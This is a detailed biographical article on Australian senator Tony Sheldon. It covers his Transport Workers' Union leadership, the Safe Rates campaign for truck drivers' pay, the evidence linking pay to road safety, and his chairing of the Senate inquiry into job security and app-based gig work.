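# Tony Sheldon's career from Transport Workers' Union leader to Labor senator

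## His career and offices, from union official to government whip

Anthony Vincent "Tony" Sheldon (born 26 August 1961) is an Australian trade unionist and Australian Labor Party politician. He has represented New South Wales in the Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, since July 2019. Before entering parliament, he led the Transport Workers' Union (TWU), which covers workers in road transport and aviation and, more recently, people who find driving and delivery work through apps.

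Sheldon's union career is relevant to Australian policy on artificial intelligence because he chaired the Senate's inquiry into adopting AI from March to November 2024. The inquiry advised on how Australia should regulate the technology. Sheldon came to the subject through wage bargaining in an industry where apps had begun to assign work and set its price. He had already named AI as a threat to workers' rights in his first speech to the Senate, five years before the inquiry.

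| Period | Office |
|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | Secretary of the TWU's New South Wales branch |
| 2006–August 2018 | National secretary of the TWU |
| 2011–2015 | Senior vice-president of New South Wales Labor |
| 2014–2019 | Chair of the road transport section, International Transport Workers' Federation |
| From July 2019 | Senator for New South Wales |
| December 2020–March 2022 | Chair of the Senate Select Committee on Job Security |
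| From July 2022 | Special Envoy for Disaster Recovery (a former post by 2026) |
| March–November 2024 | Chair of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence |
| From May 2025 | Chief Government Whip in the Senate |

### Rise through the union

Sheldon comes from a Labor family in Caringbah, in southern Sydney. In 1972 a Labor senator asked his father to stand for the local seat of Cook, but his father declined. Sheldon's first job, at 16, was running a Ferris wheel at a fair. According to *Sen. Tony Sheldon (ALP-NSW)*, the Hansard transcript of his first speech (Sheldon, 2019), he worked there for six weeks without pay on the promise of more work, which never came. According to the Australian Labor Party's biography, *Tony Sheldon*, he started out as a cleaner, bartender and garbage collector. He later studied industrial law at the University of New South Wales and completed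 Harvard University's trade union program.

The dates when Sheldon joined the Labor Party and the Transport Workers' Union (TWU) are uncertain. *Senator Tony Sheldon*, his official Parliament of Australia biography, dates his Labor membership from 1988. Sheldon told the Senate that he joined at 14, a year under the minimum age, with his father as returning officer, which would have been in the mid-1970s. He may have let his membership lapse and later renewed it, but that is a guess. A 2018 TWU statement credited him with 30 years as member, organiser, branch secretary and national secretary, which implies that he started in about 1988, but other accounts say he joined in the 1990s. He was certainly working for the union by 1994. In his first speech, he recalled that Steve Hutchins, a union leader and later a senator, called him and a colleague that year to plan a claim for a 15 per cent pay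 rise over two years. Sheldon privately thought the claim too ambitious, but the union won it.

He became secretary of the New South Wales branch in 1999 and national secretary in 2006, and held both offices at once for about two years. The letterhead on a union filing of August 2008, published by the Fair Work Commission (2008), gives him both titles. Owner Driver's *Sheldon returned as TWU head honcho* (2010) reports that he won another four-year term as national secretary unopposed in October 2010. He took credit then for membership growth of 5 per cent between 2005 and 2009, and for winning truck drivers pay for time spent waiting at Port Botany, Sydney's container port.

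A profile by Crikey (2012), an Australian news site, illustrates his methods. He had spent the previous year in a dispute with the airline Qantas, which grounded its fleet before the industrial tribunal ended the stoppages and sent the matter to arbitration. The union also had to pay Qantas $750,000 over illegal strikes in 2009. Sheldon also attacked his own party, which was then in government, calling its carbon price a "death tax" on truck drivers and its workplace minister incompetent. Crikey treated the carbon attack as a tactic to push the government to act on Safe Rates, the union's campaign for enforceable minimum pay for truck drivers. "He's a crash or crash through kind of guy," a senior figure in the party's Right faction told the site. Paul Howes, who led another large union, praised Sheldon for turning the TWU "from a loose federation into a powerful national force".

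Through his union work, Sheldon became a vice-president of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union body. In 2014, the International Transport Workers' Federation, a global group of transport unions, elected him chair of its road transport section.

### Disputes over his leadership

The most persistent controversy concerned a training fund. The New South Wales branch set it up around 2000, when Sheldon was branch secretary, to teach members and workplace delegates about safety and their industrial rights. Employers paid for it through levies in their wage agreements with the union. Labour hire firms, which employ workers and supply them to other companies, paid 1 per cent of their transport payroll. By 2007 the fund held about $1.4 million. Channel Nine's *Sunday* program attacked it in September 2007, two months before a federal election. The criticism had an obvious basis,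 because the union controlled the fund and collected money for it from the same companies it bargained with over members' wages.

The branch hired the accounting firm Deloitte, which reported in February 2008. Deloitte found no proper system of governance and no procedure for telling the fund's spending from the union's general spending. It also identified a few items that might not fit the fund's purposes. In Bus News' *TWU restructures after report identifies governance flaws*, Sheldon replied that the review had found no impropriety and exonerated the union, and that the union would carry out the recommendations immediately. "Exonerated" was generous, because without separate accounts a reviewer could hardly have shown that all the money went where it should. The reform was also slower than he promised. The company that replaced the fund did not register until March 2009 and did little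 until late 2010.

Sheldon lost a public appointment over the affair. Labor transport ministers had nominated him to the National Transport Commission, a policy body, but he withdrew in March 2008, blaming a political campaign against the union's work on road safety. Bus News' *Under-fire Sheldon quits NTC board before appointment* also reported his denial that the fund had paid for Labor candidates' campaigns at the 2007 election. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Donations made from the TWU Industrial Rights, Training and Education Fund* (2009) found that the fund had given the New South Wales Labor party very little of its money, less than $15,000 in all. Only one donation, of $1,500, was large enough to need disclosure in 2005–06, and the party corrected its return in November 2008.

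The replacement fund came up again in 2014, at a royal commission that the Coalition government had set up to investigate union governance. Evidence there showed that the trucking company Toll had agreed to pay the fund up to $150,000, and the competition regulator opened its own inquiry. The New Daily (2015) reported that Sheldon called the inquiry's outcome a vindication and the royal commission "politically motivated". The commission also examined the McLean Forum, a fund that TWU officials had created to fight union elections, and heard that it had supported a campaign to unseat the union's Queensland secretary in 2010. *Union calls for national ICAC instead of union inquiry* (The New Daily, 2014) reported that, before giving evidence, Sheldon asked why the government was spending $52 million on unions instead of creating a national body to investigate political corruption. His question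 addressed the commission's politics more than how officials had used the money.

A smaller dispute arose inside the union in December 2011, when Sheldon restructured parts of the national office and some staff lost their jobs. He said the change would prepare the union for the future, but some rival unions and former employees criticised it. Howes's praise for a more unified TWU came a few months later, though he was describing Sheldon's leadership as a whole.

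### Affiliation, factions and preselection

Unions can join the Labor Party as organisations, which is called affiliation. In New South Wales, affiliated unions choose half the delegates to the party's state conference, and unions with more members send more delegates. The conference elects the party's internal committees, including the administrative committee, which runs the party between conferences and on which Sheldon has served. Other committees help choose the party's candidates for parliament, a process called preselection. A union secretary who controls a bloc of conference votes therefore has some influence over who becomes a candidate.

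Factions join these blocs together and agree beforehand how to vote. The largest in New South Wales is the Right, also called Centre Unity, which includes the TWU. In 2011 Knott and Barry, writing for Crikey, credited the union with 40 votes at the state conference and counted $1.46 million in donations from the TWU and its state branch to New South Wales Labor since 2000. They also raised the problem of a conflict of interest, because Sheldon was running for the party's national presidency during the Qantas dispute. He did not win, but he became senior vice-president of the state party that year.

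The union's influence at conference was later found to be based on an incorrect membership figure. It had told the party it had more than 38,000 members in New South Wales. After reporters asked questions, it revised the figure to 17,800, and its delegation fell from 43 to 23, out of 429 union delegates. According to HR Career's *Transport fibs and political digs in new union claims*, a union spokesperson described this as an amendment "in line with a clarification of party requirements" and would not explain the higher figure. Sheldon no longer ran the state branch by then, but he was still national secretary and one of the best-known figures in the union's part of the Right.

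In June 2018 the Right backed Sheldon for the top of Labor's Senate ticket in New South Wales. Each state normally elects six senators at a time by proportional representation, and most voters follow the order on their party's list, so the first candidate on a major party's ticket is almost certain to win a seat. Sheldon's main contest was therefore for selection within the party. Labor's rules made his union's bloc an asset in that contest, but how much it contributed to his selection can only be inferred.

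He gave up the union leadership two months later. The official parliamentary biography lists him as national secretary until 2019, but according to press reports from August 2018, including SBS News' *Union boss Sheldon eyes NSW Senate seat*, Michael Kaine replaced him that month. The TWU (2019) confirmed this in a statement in May 2019, and said Sheldon would keep working as its co-ordinator on the gig economy until he took his seat that year. App-based work was the part of the union's business closest to his later interest in AI.

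### The first speech

Sheldon won his Senate seat at the May 2019 election, which Labor lost, and gave his first speech on 31 July. Much of it was a farewell to the union. He thanked colleagues by name, vowed not to rest until parliament restored Safe Rates, and called the royal commission a "wretched abuse of executive power" that had found no case for him to answer.

Sheldon began the policy part with technology companies, calling Uber, Amazon, Facebook and Google "unaccountable titans" and promising to "disrupt the disrupters". He wanted a tax on digital revenue like the 3 per cent levy France had just introduced, and "real laws, not toothless voluntary codes" to protect workers, consumers and small businesses, including their rights over data. He described transport as the first industry to feel a disruption that would reach every other, and said the gig economy, tech platforms, artificial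 intelligence and worker surveillance threatened working people's basic rights. He asked for fair pay and superannuation (compulsory retirement savings) for gig workers, and said he welcomed the good that innovation had brought.

The passage is only limited evidence of Sheldon's early view of AI, because the term appears once, in a list, and he attached no proposal to it. It does show that in 2019 he already saw AI as a workplace issue and preferred binding law to voluntary codes for the companies behind such technology.

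Sheldon's well-known promise to serve "as a trade unionist first, and a parliamentarian second" appears in *About Tony*, the biography on his website, as a declaration he made after the 2019 election. It does not appear in the Hansard text of the speech, so it is better treated as his description of himself than as a pledge to the Senate.

### Government posts

Labor won office in May 2022, and on 24 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appointed Sheldon to the new position of Special Envoy for Disaster Recovery. His task, set out in PM Transcripts' *Statement on new Special Envoy for Disaster Recovery* (2022), was to work with the emergency management minister, Murray Watt, and help support reach communities after fires and floods. As an envoy, he was not a minister and ran no department. In a sharp response published by the NSW Nationals, part of the opposition Coalition, their senator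 Perin Davey objected that Labor had removed an independent commissioner, who answered questions at Senate hearings, and had given one of its own a title without saying what he would do or whom he would answer to. The government's announcement was vague on both points. Sheldon still held the post in early 2025, when he worked in northern New South Wales during ex-Tropical Cyclone Alfred. By 2026 his website listed it among his former roles.

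Voters re-elected him in May 2025 for a six-year term ending in June 2031. On 9 May he became Chief Government Whip in the Senate. The whip makes sure the party's senators are in the chamber for votes, arranges "pairs" so that an absence on one side cancels an absence on the other, organises speaking lists and counts votes. Labor has no majority in the Senate and needs support from other parties to pass contested bills, so a missing government senator can lead to a lost vote. The job gives him influence over how the chamber runs but no authority over any area of policy, including AI.

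Sheldon was still serving as whip in mid-2026, according to his website, and was still a senator late that year. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Senator Tony Sheldon* includes a joint release of 3 November 2026 in which he and three ministers announced mobile training units for far west New South Wales.

### What a Senate select committee can do

Sheldon worked on AI in a select committee, a temporary body that the Senate creates to inquire into one subject. The resolution creating it sets the questions, the deadline and how many members each side may nominate. Government and opposition senators sit on it, usually with someone from the minor parties or an independent. A standing committee, by contrast, lasts for the whole parliament. Sheldon has also chaired a standing committee, the Education and Employment Legislation Committee, for most of the time since August 2022.

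A select committee invites written submissions, questions witnesses in public and can order people to appear or hand over documents. The chair runs the hearings and puts forward the draft report. Members who disagree with the majority can attach a dissenting report, and those who partly agree can add their own comments. The committee can recommend a law but cannot make one or bind a minister, and it dissolves after reporting. The Senate expects a government response within three months, but governments often miss that deadline.

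A committee chair's influence depends a good deal on which party is in government. Sheldon chaired the inquiry into job security while Labor was in opposition, so its recommendations went to Coalition ministers who had little reason to adopt them. The AI inquiry reported to a Labor government.

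## The campaign to tie truck drivers' pay to road safety

The TWU based its Safe Rates campaign on the claim that the speeding, fatigue and worn brakes behind truck crashes often result from the price large customers pay for freight. Road law deals mainly with the driver, but the union argued that a legal minimum rate for drivers would save lives.

### From freight prices to crashes

Large customers sit at the top of the supply chain, above all the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths, which together had about 70 per cent of the grocery market in 2016. *Compromising Road Transport Supply Chain Regulation* (Rawling, Johnstone and Nossar, 2017) describes how such customers set the freight price and the delivery times. A big carrier that wins the contract often cannot cover its own drivers' agreed wages at that price. It passes some of the work to a smaller fleet at a lower rate, and the fleet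 may pass it to an owner-driver for even less. Owner-drivers run their own trucks as independent contractors, and they lose the job if they refuse a poor rate. At a 2013 hearing, a Coles transport manager said under cross-examination that his performance targets included cutting transport costs by 5 per cent in a year.

The method of payment adds to the pressure. Nearly 66 per cent of Australian long-haul drivers are paid by the kilometre, according to figures cited in *Safe rates and unpaid labor* (2020), and many earn nothing while they queue or load. A hypothetical driver paid 50 cents a kilometre would earn $400 for an 800-kilometre trip. At an average of 80 kilometres an hour, the drive would take 10 hours, so the driver would earn $40 an hour. Four unpaid hours of queueing and loading would cut that rate to about $28.57. Averaging 100 kilometres an hour would save two hours and raise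 it to about $33.33. Skipping a rest break also saves time, and an owner-driver can save money by putting off repairs.

Waiting is tiring in itself. None of the Australian drivers interviewed for *Impact of work and coping factors on mental health* (2023) were paid for it. They said queueing technically counted as rest in their logbooks, but they still had to stay alert and keep moving the truck up the line. Customers also have little reason to shorten a queue that costs them nothing. Ann Williamson and Rena Friswell, in a study reported by Owner Driver, concluded that compulsory pay for waiting would probably reduce both the waiting and drivers' weekly hours.

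### The 2012 Act and its tribunal

The proposal had expert support before it became law. In a 2008 review for the National Transport Commission, Michael Quinlan and Lance Wright recommended mandatory safe rates for employees and owner-drivers. Sheldon had withdrawn from joining the commission's board that March. The federal Labor government took up the review's conclusions, and the *Road Safety Remuneration Act 2012* came into force on 1 July that year. In *National road safety tribunal to improve safety for Australian road users*, Bill Shorten (2012), then the workplace relations minister, put the toll of truck accidents at around 250 deaths and more than 1,000 serious injuries a year.

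The Act created the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal, which could set pay for employee drivers above the industry award, the legal minimum for their occupation. The tribunal could also set minimum rates for contractors, who were entitled to them whatever their contracts said. Its orders could cover waiting, loading, working hours and methods of payment.

Besides the driver's direct employer or hirer, these orders could bind the businesses that sent or received the goods, any intermediary in the freight contract, and companies running sites where an average of at least five trucks a day loaded or unloaded. Drivers, businesses and unions could all apply for an order. Before making one, the tribunal had to consult on a draft and consider the effect on business viability, regional areas and the national economy. An order could last up to four years, and courts could fine those who broke it.

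It is hard to measure how much of this was Sheldon's doing. When he stepped down in 2018, the TWU credited him with "leading the charge for Safe Rates". In the same statement, it called Michael Kaine, his deputy and successor, the leading figure behind the strategy and the idea of a road safety watchdog. Sheldon's main contribution was probably political. His public attacks on Labor over the carbon price, which Crikey read as pressure for Safe Rates, fit that role.

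### The 2016 order and the abolition

The tribunal's first order, which took effect in 2014, set no minimum rates and imposed few obligations on customers. By then the Coalition, which wanted to abolish the tribunal, had won government.

The second order, made in December 2015, went much further. It set the first national minimum rates for contractor drivers, though only in supermarket and long-distance work. The tribunal started from a cost model by the accounting firm KPMG and lowered some of the rates after consultation. Drivers would recover the cost of running their trucks and be paid for waiting, loading, cleaning and repairs. The two businesses above the hirer in the supply chain would have to audit the hirer's payments every year. Rawling and colleagues, who support the order, point out that a supermarket could escape the audit duty by putting an extra intermediary between itself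 and the carrier.

Owner-drivers had a more immediate worry about losing work. The order's minimum rates raised the cost of contractors but not of employees, so a carrier could respond by replacing its owner-drivers with its own staff. The National Road Transport Association (NatRoad), which represents freight businesses from owner-drivers to large fleets, warned that many of its members would do so. Rawling and colleagues think hirers exaggerated the threat, but they accept that setting contractors' rates in isolation was a structural flaw. The order also defined hirers so broadly that it covered householders who engaged a contractor to move their furniture interstate.

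NatRoad organised at least two truck convoys to Parliament House in Canberra. *The Australian* reported that the order could bankrupt up to 80 per cent of the country's 35,000 contractor drivers, and Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull said it would put tens of thousands of small firms out of business. Sheldon replied that low rates were already bankrupting owner-drivers, that NatRoad was spreading misinformation, and that thousands of owner-drivers in the union supported the order. Neither side had much evidence. According to Rawling and colleagues, New South Wales has had minimum rates for local owner-drivers in many sectors since 1979 without serious harm to transport businesses. This counts against the bankruptcy forecasts, although local work is a different market from interstate haulage.

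Fully Loaded's *Review sees benefit in RSRT removal* reported that on 1 April 2016 the tribunal refused to postpone the minimum rates, although even the TWU had recommended a delay. The Federal Court suspended the order the same day, then lifted the suspension on 7 April. The union applied to put off the long-distance rates until January 2017, but by then it had lost the support of the independent and minor-party senators whose votes had protected the tribunal. On 18 April both houses passed a bill to abolish the tribunal. It and its orders ceased to operate on 21 April, two weeks after the minimum rates took effect.

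### What the research shows about pay and crashes

The most quoted figures are American. *Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002) presents three studies done for the federal trucking regulator. In a comparison of more than 100 carriers, 10 per cent higher total compensation was associated with 9.2 per cent fewer crashes. The comparison covered a single point in time, and companies that paid well may also have been better run.

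Their second study followed 11,540 drivers at one large carrier, J.B. Hunt, from 13 months before a major pay rise to 13 months after it. Drivers with a 10 per cent higher base rate were 34 per cent less likely to crash, though later accounts, including Belzer's own, put the figure at 40 per cent. This is stronger evidence, because the researchers tracked individuals and allowed for age, time with the company and distance driven. But Hunt made other changes at the same time, such as promising to get drivers home within two weeks of a request, and the average age of its workforce rose from 38 to almost 42. Among drivers who received a raise during the study, each 10 per cent increase was associated with only a 6 per cent fall in crash risk, and some of that fall reflected which drivers got the raises.

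The third study surveyed 1,000 drivers at truck stops and analysed the employees paid by the mile. A 10 per cent higher pay rate lowered the estimated chance of a crash in the past year from 13.8 to 10.9 per cent. The pay result was statistically significant, but the model as a whole was not.

Higher pay could make the same drivers more careful, or it could attract better drivers. Belzer and colleagues suggest that the distinction may not matter for public policy, since the roads become safer either way. The distinction matters more for a national minimum rate, because one carrier can hire good drivers away from its rivals, while an entire industry has to attract them from other work.

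Australian research has looked more at how drivers are paid than at how much. In The Conversation's *FactCheck* (2016), Quinlan cited a finding that drivers on trip-based pay drove 15 kilometres an hour faster on average than those on fixed pay. A Monash University study reported in Fully Loaded's *Piece rates encourage road risk* found that up to 10 per cent of drivers on piece rates used amphetamines, compared with almost none of those on time-based pay. Peter Garske, who spoke for trucking employers, replied that a driver inclined to break the rules would do so however he was paid.

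Speeding and drug use are risk factors for crashes. To study crashes themselves, Soro used data on 1,038 long-distance drivers in New South Wales and Western Australia, comparing drivers who had crashed with 844 who had not. Drivers paid by distance had higher odds of a crash than those paid by time or by trip, and drivers paid for loading had lower odds. But owner-drivers had lower odds than employees, an awkward result for an order that covered only owner-drivers. Company culture may also matter. *Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety* cites a 2017 Australian study by Newnam and colleagues in which better pay was associated with safer driving only where the workplace already had a good safety climate.

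Quinlan judged the evidence for a link between pay and safety "persuasive", and Belzer, who reviewed his article, agreed. Both men's research underlies the union's case, so their judgment was not independent. Ryley and Belzer (2024), in *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*, found fewer crashes among carriers in American counties where truck drivers earned more relative to local household incomes. The study used average pay in each area, not what each carrier paid. The case for paying drivers for their waiting time is stronger than any estimate of how many crashes a general pay rise would prevent.

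### The government's reviews

The Coalition government appointed the consultant Rex Deighton-Smith to review the system in November 2013, and he reported the following April, before the tribunal had set any rates. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Road Safety Remuneration System in Australia* (2019), he disputes that there was a safety crisis. Quinlan and Wright had written that deaths in crashes involving articulated trucks had not changed since the early 1990s. There were 181 such deaths in 1992 and 182 in 2007, but the trend across the whole period from 1986 was a fall of about five a year. Over 24 years, deaths per kilometre travelled fell by 76 per cent for articulated trucks and 70 per cent for all vehicles.

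He also found no better safety record in New South Wales, even though the state has long set rates. The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025), whose road transport section Sheldon used to chair, claims that the state's system has saved at least 205 lives. Road deaths also depend on highways, vehicles and traffic, so state totals are weak evidence of whether pay rules improve safety. Deighton-Smith considered the research evidence for a link weak because the main papers reached such different results. As Rawling and colleagues point out, he nevertheless accepted in his 2014 review that some link was likely, and his doubts were mostly about its size.

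The consulting firm PwC completed a second review in January 2016. It estimated that the two orders would cost the economy more than $2 billion over 15 years, with benefits below costs in every case, Fully Loaded reported. PwC recommended abolition, though it also expected drivers to gain from higher pay and fewer crashes. In 2011, before the Act passed, PwC had estimated that a tribunal would cut heavy vehicle crashes by 25 per cent if almost all owner-drivers received higher rates, according to Owner Driver. The 2016 estimate was also a forecast, because the minimum rates had not started. PwC described the research on pay and safety as very limited and focused on employees, while the new rates were for contractors.

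The government estimated that abolition would save $444.5 million a year. *Certification of independent review* (Parker, 2016), a letter from a senior official in the employment department, lists this figure as a change in costs to business. The figure leaves out the value of any crashes avoided, so it is not an estimate of net benefit.

The Coalition objected to the tribunal's cost and also argued that it duplicated the work of existing safety regulators and hurt family businesses. The union replied that regulators reach the driver only after the customer has set the price and the deadline. Fully Loaded's *TWU highlights fatality risk to Senate inquiry* reported that by 2017 the union was blaming low rates and long hours for a rise in truck deaths. The tribunal's abolition is a poor explanation for any such rise, because the minimum rates had lasted only two weeks. A 2024 federal law revived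 standard-setting for road transport.

### Coles and the International Labour Organization

The union also put pressure on customers directly, mainly Coles. It used the tribunal's hearings to question Coles managers about cost-cutting, and in 2015 it said publicly that pressure from Coles was leading drivers to break the law. Coles argued that the tribunal imposed heavy costs on a complex industry. After the abolition, the union's New South Wales secretary accused Coles in the left-wing paper Solidarity of lobbying in Canberra against the tribunal.

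The tactic made sense even without a tribunal, since a supermarket can change conditions for thousands of drivers through its own contracts. The union also wanted a law because a supermarket can stop doing so whenever it likes. Fully Loaded's *Sheldon steps down from TWU* reports that the two sides had settled their long feud by August 2018. In May 2019, senior representatives of Coles and Woolworths came to the TWU's national council to discuss safe supply chains.

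Sheldon took the same argument abroad in October 2015, when he led a delegation to the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. The TWU credits him with leading talks there that made customers' payments and accountability a road safety issue. The meeting called for expert guidelines, which the agency published in 2020. According to Ryley and Belzer, the guidelines recommend sustainable pay for drivers and rates that take account of necessary work outside the cab. They are not binding. South Korea legislated for safe rates in 2018, but the scheme covered only container and bulk cement trucks, about 6 per cent of the country's commercial freight vehicles, and lapsed at the end of 2022.

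### From owner-drivers to app workers

In his last role at the union, Sheldon worked on the gig economy. In 2019, Kaine praised him for helping to give gig workers "the tools to stand up to companies exploiting them".

Like the owner-drivers in the Safe Rates campaign, most food delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers worked as contractors, supplied their own vehicles and took whatever price the company offered. They usually earned nothing while waiting for the next job. The 2012 Act had dealt with the same problem in trucking by giving contractors a minimum rate and placing duties on the businesses above them. Apps gave companies more direct control, because software could set the price and assign the work one job at a time.

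## The Senate inquiry into job security and gig work

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Job Security on 10 December 2020, while the Coalition was in government. Crikey credited the inquiry to Labor, which needed votes from other parties to create it. The committee examined insecure work, a loose term that covers casual jobs, fixed-term contracts, labour hire and on-demand platform work.

Sheldon became chair on 17 December and stayed until 30 March 2022. His deputy was Matthew Canavan of the Nationals. The other members were Jess Walsh (Labor), Mehreen Faruqi (Greens) and Ben Small (Liberal), so Labor and the Greens could outvote the Coalition. The committee held 27 public hearings, some of them by video. In the Senate Select Committee on Job Security (2021) transcript for 27 July, Sheldon explains that members would have been in Perth that day if not for pandemic travel limits.

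| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | On-demand platform work |
| October 2021 | Aged care, universities, the public service and government purchasing |
| November 2021 | Labour hire and contracting |
| February 2022 | Casual work, and revised proposals on insecure work generally |
| March 2022 | Possible retaliation against seasonal workers who had given evidence |

### Questioning the companies

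The gig companies appeared at the first hearing, on 12 April 2021. Uber had reported that its Uber Eats riders in Sydney earned $21.55 an hour at peak meal times. According to HR Career's *Food apps face Senate*, Sheldon asked Matthew Denman, the general manager of Uber Eats, whether he knew that the minimum for casual employees was $24.80. Denman said he did. "So you're paying below the minimum wage," Sheldon replied, adding that this was at the busiest times. Denman answered that riders might be running errands or earning money on another app between trips (The New Daily, 2021).

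Sheldon had compared the company's own figure with a legal minimum that did not apply to its contractors. At other times he made speeches. Vice quotes him telling one company's representative that people were "having to work one, two and three jobs" to pay for rent and food.

The committee also sent companies and government agencies almost 1,000 written questions, and some answers were more revealing than the hearings. When employers declined to appear, members from both sides agreed they should attend. Most gave in, and the committee ordered the rest to appear.

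Menulog, a food delivery company, told the first hearing that it was "morally obligated to do more" and would try out minimum wages and entitlements for riders who worked only for it. Sadler reported in *Gig economy giants open to some reform* that Menulog's competitors would discuss minimum standards but would not reclassify their workers as employees or guarantee them a minimum wage.

### What an hour of gig work paid

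The Senate Select Committee on Job Security's *First interim report* (2021) gives estimates of gig workers' pay from the companies and the union, with the companies' estimates about twice as high. Accenture, a consulting firm working for Uber, estimated that Uber Eats riders in Sydney earned $20.74 to $21.97 an hour after costs. The Transport Workers' Union's surveys put hourly earnings at $10.42 for food delivery and $12.85 for ride-hailing. Accenture's figure covered only the main mealtimes. The union's food delivery survey had just 209 respondents, who had chosen to take part, and it included costs that Accenture left out, such as phones, registration and insurance.

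Even Uber's figure was below the casual minimum, which includes a 25 per cent loading to make up for the lack of paid leave. Without the loading, the minimum would have been $19.84, slightly less than Accenture's estimate. But Sheldon's comparison with the casual rate was fair, because Uber's riders had no paid leave either.

Much of the disagreement was about whether to count waiting time when calculating hourly pay. Uber said that more than 98 per cent of its drivers and riders earned at least the minimum wage after costs, but it counted only the time they spent driving or delivering. A driver who made $20 after costs in an hour logged on, with 40 minutes of it spent on trips, would earn $30 an hour by Uber's method but $20 an hour if waiting time were included. Esteban Salazar, a delivery rider, told the committee he had once made $15 in six hours, most of it spent waiting outside in the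 cold and rain.

Dominic Taylor, Uber's general manager in Australia, said the company might support a minimum rate for time on trips, but that paying for waiting time would force it to put drivers on fixed shifts. The committee heard a different account from New York, which had set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers in 2019 and capped the number of vehicles. Michael Reich, an economist who helped design the pay rule, and Rodney Stiles, a former official at the city's taxi regulator, said the city's rate per mile and per minute took account of the time drivers spent without passengers. If a driver was logged on to two apps at once, the regulator counted that time only once.

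Stiles said drivers' pay rose by hundreds of millions of dollars in the first year while passengers waited less. Reich found that fares rose by 5 to 10 per cent, about the same as in cities without the rule. Both men had worked on the policy. Their evidence shows that a regulator can allow for waiting time without imposing shifts. But Uber and its rival Lyft responded by limiting when New York drivers could log on, so Taylor's warning about flexibility had some basis.

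### Injuries and deaths

Five delivery riders died on Australian roads within about 11 weeks in late 2020. Michael Kaine, Sheldon's successor at the TWU, told the committee that none of their families received the workers' compensation an employee's family would get. Safe Work Australia, the national safety agency, counted three deaths among food delivery workers in 2019 and five in 2020, but warned that its figures were incomplete because most riders were not employees. Menulog recorded 647 incidents between January 2020 and May 2021, including 85 injuries and four serious injuries.

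These counts do not show whether app work was more dangerous than the same work done by employees, because there were no reliable figures for how many people did app work or for how long. The committee had better evidence that riders had an incentive to rush. In a written answer, Menulog said its riders could safely make about two deliveries an hour at $11 to $12 each, or $22 to $24 an hour before costs. A rider who wanted to reach the casual minimum wage therefore had to hurry or take orders from a second app. Sheldon had made the same argument about truck drivers for years, and Menulog's own figures supported it for delivery riders.

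Gig workers' insurance depended on the company. Uber offered a $500,000 death benefit. Ola, another ride-hailing company, cancelled its drivers' accident cover in June 2020 to save money. Deliveroo at first included riders' earnings when it calculated its workers' compensation premiums, but the state schemes often rejected injured riders' claims because the riders were contractors. Deliveroo then bought private insurance.

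### Management by app

A delivery app chooses which rider to offer a job, sets the price and estimates how long the trip should take. Ashley Moreland, who had delivered food for four years, said his app offered him work based on how close he was to the restaurant, so he was always thinking about speed and often disregarded traffic signals. Another rider, Assad Manzoor, said a company would phone him if he took a wrong turn. He had lost access to two apps, for reasons such as a single late delivery, and could not afford to challenge the decisions.

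Researchers led by Paula McDonald, a professor at Queensland University of Technology, had described this kind of control in a study for the Victorian government. Workers usually could not see how the software set the price of a job. Customers' ratings affected workers' standing, and the app tracked their productivity more closely than a supervisor could.

Emma Dawson, who ran the think tank Per Capita, told the inquiry that drivers who turned jobs down often stopped getting offers, but Ola told it there was no penalty. The committee could not settle the point without the companies' records of who was offered which jobs.

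Deliveroo gave evidence that a trained member of staff reviewed every decision to drop a rider. A month later, in May 2021, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, ruled that the company had unfairly dismissed a rider, Diego Franco, over his delivery times. It also found that he was an employee, partly because of how much control Deliveroo could exercise over his work. A full bench overturned the ruling in August 2022, after the High Court had decided that a worker's status generally depends on the terms of the written contract. Companies write those contracts, so evidence of control by software then counted for much less.

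### The proposals of June 2021

The committee made 15 recommendations on platform work. It wanted the *Fair Work Act 2009* to define "employee" more broadly, and the Fair Work Commission to be able to extend rights to dependent workers who still fell outside the definition. It also proposed a low-cost national tribunal for contractors who worked alone and had little bargaining power. Under existing law, these contractors could challenge an unfair contract in court, but at their own expense, and courts had received only 16 such cases since 2014.

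Several recommendations aimed to fill gaps in data on platform work. The Australian Bureau of Statistics would count platform workers every quarter and record their injuries, and a federal regulator might gain the power to demand data from platforms on pay and hours. Other recommendations would have made platforms pay workers' compensation premiums and required governments to set minimum labour standards for the companies they hired.

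### Labour hire and publicly funded jobs

The later reports focused less on apps. In his foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Job Security's *The job insecurity report* (2022), Sheldon described miners, factory workers and builders who had worked through labour hire firms for up to ten years. They earned 24 to 40 per cent less than directly employed colleagues doing the same work. This range comes from accounts of particular workplaces and is not an estimate for the whole industry.

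Governments were also paying for insecure work. Aged care workers on part-time contracts told the committee that their hours changed sharply from week to week, and that they could lose later shifts if they refused one. Some academics had worked as casuals for more than 20 years. In disability care, the Australian Services Union explained that the National Disability Insurance Scheme set its prices high enough to cover award wages, but that platforms could supply self-employed carers for less. The committee proposed that every support worker in the scheme get at least the award's pay and conditions.

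By February 2022 the committee had moved from trying to fit more gig workers into the definition of employee to recommending that the Fair Work Act cover all forms of work. The Fair Work Commission would set fair rates for contractors as well as employees, rule on harsh contracts and make orders covering whole groups of workers. The proposal was close to the Safe Rates model for owner-drivers.

### The Coalition and One Nation object

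In a Senate speech on job security, Canavan accepted that Sheldon's complaints deserved investigation and that the law might be lagging behind companies like Uber, but he doubted that Sheldon had found the solutions.

Canavan and Small signed dissenting reports that were much harsher. In June 2021 they called the inquiry a "political farce" and compared the proposed tribunal to the road transport tribunal abolished in 2016. They objected to the use of the union's small survey and to how often unions had appeared. They also complained that the majority had left out McDonald's evidence that only 2.7 per cent of platform workers earned all their income from platform work. In 2022 they added that the TWU had itself advertised for part-time organisers on three-month contracts.

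Some of this criticism was justified. The chair had led the union that supplied much of the evidence, and the majority made at least one mistake in the workers' favour. The Senate Select Committee on Job Security acknowledged in its *Corrigendum to interim report tabled in June 2021* that a figure it had presented as riders' earnings was what consumers believed riders earned. The 2.7 per cent figure is less damaging than the dissenters thought, because people can depend on money that is only part of their income. In Accenture's survey for Uber, 57 per cent of Uber Eats workers called their earnings from the app essential.

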